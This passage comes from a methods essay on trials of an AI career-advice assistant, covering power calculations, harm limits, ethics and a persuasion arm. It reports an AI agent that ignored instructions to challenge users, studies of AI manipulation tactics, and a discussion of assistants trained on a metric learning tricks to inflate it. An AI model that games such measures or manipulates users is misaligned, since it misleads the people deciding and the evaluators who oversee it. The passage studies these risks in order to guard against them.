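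Measuring people before the session reduces the sample needed. If scores before and after correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first score removes about half of the variation, and the sample needed to detect a *d* of 0.1 falls from 1,570 to about 800 per arm. This adjustment works for knowledge or values but not for regret, which nobody can measure before the decision. Even with some adjustment of this kind and about 1,000 people on each side of the comparison, Baier expects to detect an effect of the extra conversation only if it is at least 0.118 standard deviations.

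The team should therefore begin with the smallest difference that would change someone's decision. If a careers service would replace its form only for a gain of 0.2, 392 people per arm are enough. An estimated gain of 0.05 would then have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.19. That would rule out the gain the service wanted, but it wouldn't show that the assistant and the form are equally good.

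### Many tests and limits on harm

With a dozen measures, some will probably improve by chance. The simplest protection is to choose a single main outcome and treat the others as supporting evidence. To make a separate claim for each of the five families, the team can test each at the 1% level instead of 5%. The sample needed to detect a *d* of 0.2 then rises from 392 to about 580 per arm. Baier limits her main outcomes to three, two of them averages of several measures, and corrects for multiple tests within each group of related measures.

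For some measures, the team only needs to show that the assistant does no harm. These might include mood, the quiz on the two offers and a rating of how free people felt to disagree with the assistant. How sure people feel about their choice shouldn't be one of them, since some choices are close. As with the vetoes described earlier, the team sets a limit for each measure in advance, such as a fall of 0.2 standard deviations. The assistant passes this non-inferiority test if the results rule out a larger fall.

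Requiring an assistant to pass several such tests takes a larger sample. If a harmless assistant has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five (0.8⁵). *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) found that, in simulations of software experiments, the chance of a correct decision could fall as low as 30% when the target was 80%. For an 80% chance of passing all five tests, each would need a power of about 96%, which takes about 670 people per arm with a limit of 0.2.

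A limit of 0.2 would also miss small harms. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, people who discussed emotional issues with an AI for a month ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. A single conversation had no such effect. A harm of that size could matter if millions of people used an assistant every day, but a forty-minute session would be too short to detect it. That would take a trial of thousands of people over weeks.

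### Did the assistant do what the team specified?

A trial tests the conversations people had, which may differ from those the developers intended. The career agent that Nepal and colleagues audited rarely challenged people, and it did so about as often in the study where the researchers had told it to ask gently challenging questions as in the one where they hadn't. It followed its limit on reply length much better, though less often as conversations went on.

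Nepal and colleagues recommend replacing instructions about manner with rules that someone can check. "Don't be too agreeable" might become "use at most one phrase of praise per reply, and none in a reply that asks for a decision". Where rewording doesn't help, a separate model could be used only to raise one counterargument per session. For Ruth, the team might require the assistant to ask at least three questions about each job and make no recommendation. The team would then report how many conversations met each rule.

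The main analysis should include every conversation, even those in which the assistant broke the rules. Dropping them would undo the random assignment, because an assistant may break a rule more often with people who hesitate. The team should also record the exact model version and keep it fixed during the trial. An audit that finds no violations doesn't prove the assistant was harmless, since Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how much people changed their minds.

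### Once developers train on the measure

A measure that passes all these tests may stop working when developers use it to improve their assistant. Suppose a developer tries 100 versions and keeps the one with the highest score on the rating of written reasons. Each version's score combines its real effect on people's preferences with an unrelated effect, such as teaching people phrases that coders like. Across the versions, the real effects have a standard deviation of 1 point and the unrelated effects 2 points. Even if the developer is honest, the winner will score about 5.6 points above the average, but only about 1.1 of those points will come from a better effect on preferences.

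Training directly on the score is worse than using it to choose between versions, because the model can learn tricks that none of the earlier versions used. For example, a model rewarded whenever someone mentions a drawback will learn to get one mentioned in every session, whether or not the person then weighs it. The evidence for the measure covers only assistants that weren't trained to raise it. The persuasion arm showed that one persuasive assistant couldn't raise the measure, but it didn't test an assistant with thousands of rounds of practice at raising it.

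For this reason, the developer shouldn't hold the instruments. A university group or a public body could, as long as developers don't pay it according to the results. It would publish the account of what makes a preference better, the table of predictions and the retired questions, but keep the current questions secret. It would replace them regularly and repeat the persuasion arm with each new set. Secrecy makes outside criticism harder, so the evaluator would need to show the current questions to a few critics who agree to keep them confidential.

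The group should also limit how often a developer can submit an assistant. A developer who could submit 100 versions and see every score could pick the highest-scoring one without seeing any of the questions. Measures that take months, such as whether people have left their jobs, are harder to train on because each round takes so long. But a developer with records of its users' careers could eventually train on those measures too.

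### Cost, ethics and personal choices

The first objection is likely to be cost. A trial that can detect a *d* of 0.2 and loses as many people as Schimpf and colleagues' did would have to recruit about 2,500 people for its four arms. Paying each of them £40 would cost £100,000, before salaries. Developers also replace their models so often that the nine-month results would describe an assistant that few people still use. But the persuasion arm tests the measures, not the assistant, so the team doesn't have to repeat it for each new model as long as the questions stay secret. Results from the same-day measures can be ready within weeks, so the team could repeat that part for each major version. Finding out whether people regret their decisions takes longer, so those results will always lag behind the current model.

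The ethical objection to the persuasion arm is stronger, because people may act on what an AI tells them. *Tailored to you* (Luettgau et al., 2026) found that people reported following an AI's advice on careers, health and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. Ruth could end up in the wrong job because she was randomly assigned to the persuasion arm.

The team can reduce that risk by enrolling only people who find both offers acceptable, debriefing them before they leave the session and leaving them at least a week to reply. Sabour and colleagues also excluded people with mental or physical health conditions. The debriefing should be more than a paragraph at the end. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz, and participants in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) could withdraw their data after learning of the deception.

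*Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* describes the evidence on how well debriefing works as scant. However, *Debriefing works* found that people's belief in fake news stories had declined a week after a detailed debriefing. In *Unringing the bell*, only a very small number of the people given false memories still reported one three days after the debriefing, but 22 of the 123 participants didn't answer the follow-up, and the unhappiest may have been among them. Both studies concern false beliefs, and a preference may be harder to undo because there is no fact to correct.

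The team should therefore call people after three days to check whether more of them than chance would predict still favour the job the assistant pushed. If so, the team should tell them and stop using the arm. With these safeguards, the arm seems defensible, since Ruth will probably face more pressure from the consultancy's recruiter, who won't debrief her afterwards. An ethics committee that disagreed could ask for imaginary offers instead, though the choices would then be less realistic.

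The last objection is that a standard protocol can't judge something as personal as what Ruth wants from her life. That would be true if the protocol scored people by which job they chose, but it standardises the questions and the timing, and people supply and weight their own values. It also evaluates the assistant across hundreds of people rather than judging Ruth. Still, the choice of measures favours some ways of deciding. Someone who accepts whichever job her family prefers may be at peace with that, but a coder who looks for weighed drawbacks will give her a low score. The team could ask people beforehand how they like to make decisions and check whether the assistant helps only those who like to argue things through.

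### A version for a small team

A small team that can afford only 300 participants should keep the assistant, form and persuasion arms, with 100 people in each, and drop the arm with no support. It would no longer learn whether reflection is better than nothing, but it could still compare the assistant with the form, a cheap alternative, and test its measures. It would have to judge gains by comparing people's scores before and after the session, so it could use only measures that people can take twice.

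The team can keep costs down by collecting five things: ratings of values before and after the session, a short quiz on the offers, a written statement of reasons for blind coding, a rating of how far people stand by their preference after the note, and a three-month follow-up with the five regret questions. The form and the note cost almost nothing, and two volunteers can code 300 short statements in a few days. The team should publish its predictions, its exact questions and an audit of perhaps 50 conversations.

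With 100 people per arm, the trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 or more between the assistant and the form. If the true difference is 0.1, the trial has roughly a 10% chance of detecting it, so a null result would not rule out a difference of that size. The persuasion arm is much more informative at this sample size, because persuasion often has large effects. About 35 people per arm, each making one decision, would usually be enough to detect a gap as large as the one Sabour and colleagues found in the emotional situations. A small team can therefore find out whether persuasion can raise scores on its preferred measure, even if it can't find out whether its assistant works.

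Small teams could answer the second question together. If ten of them used the same form, note and quiz, and published each participant's results, they would have 1,000 people per arm, enough to detect a difference of about 0.13.
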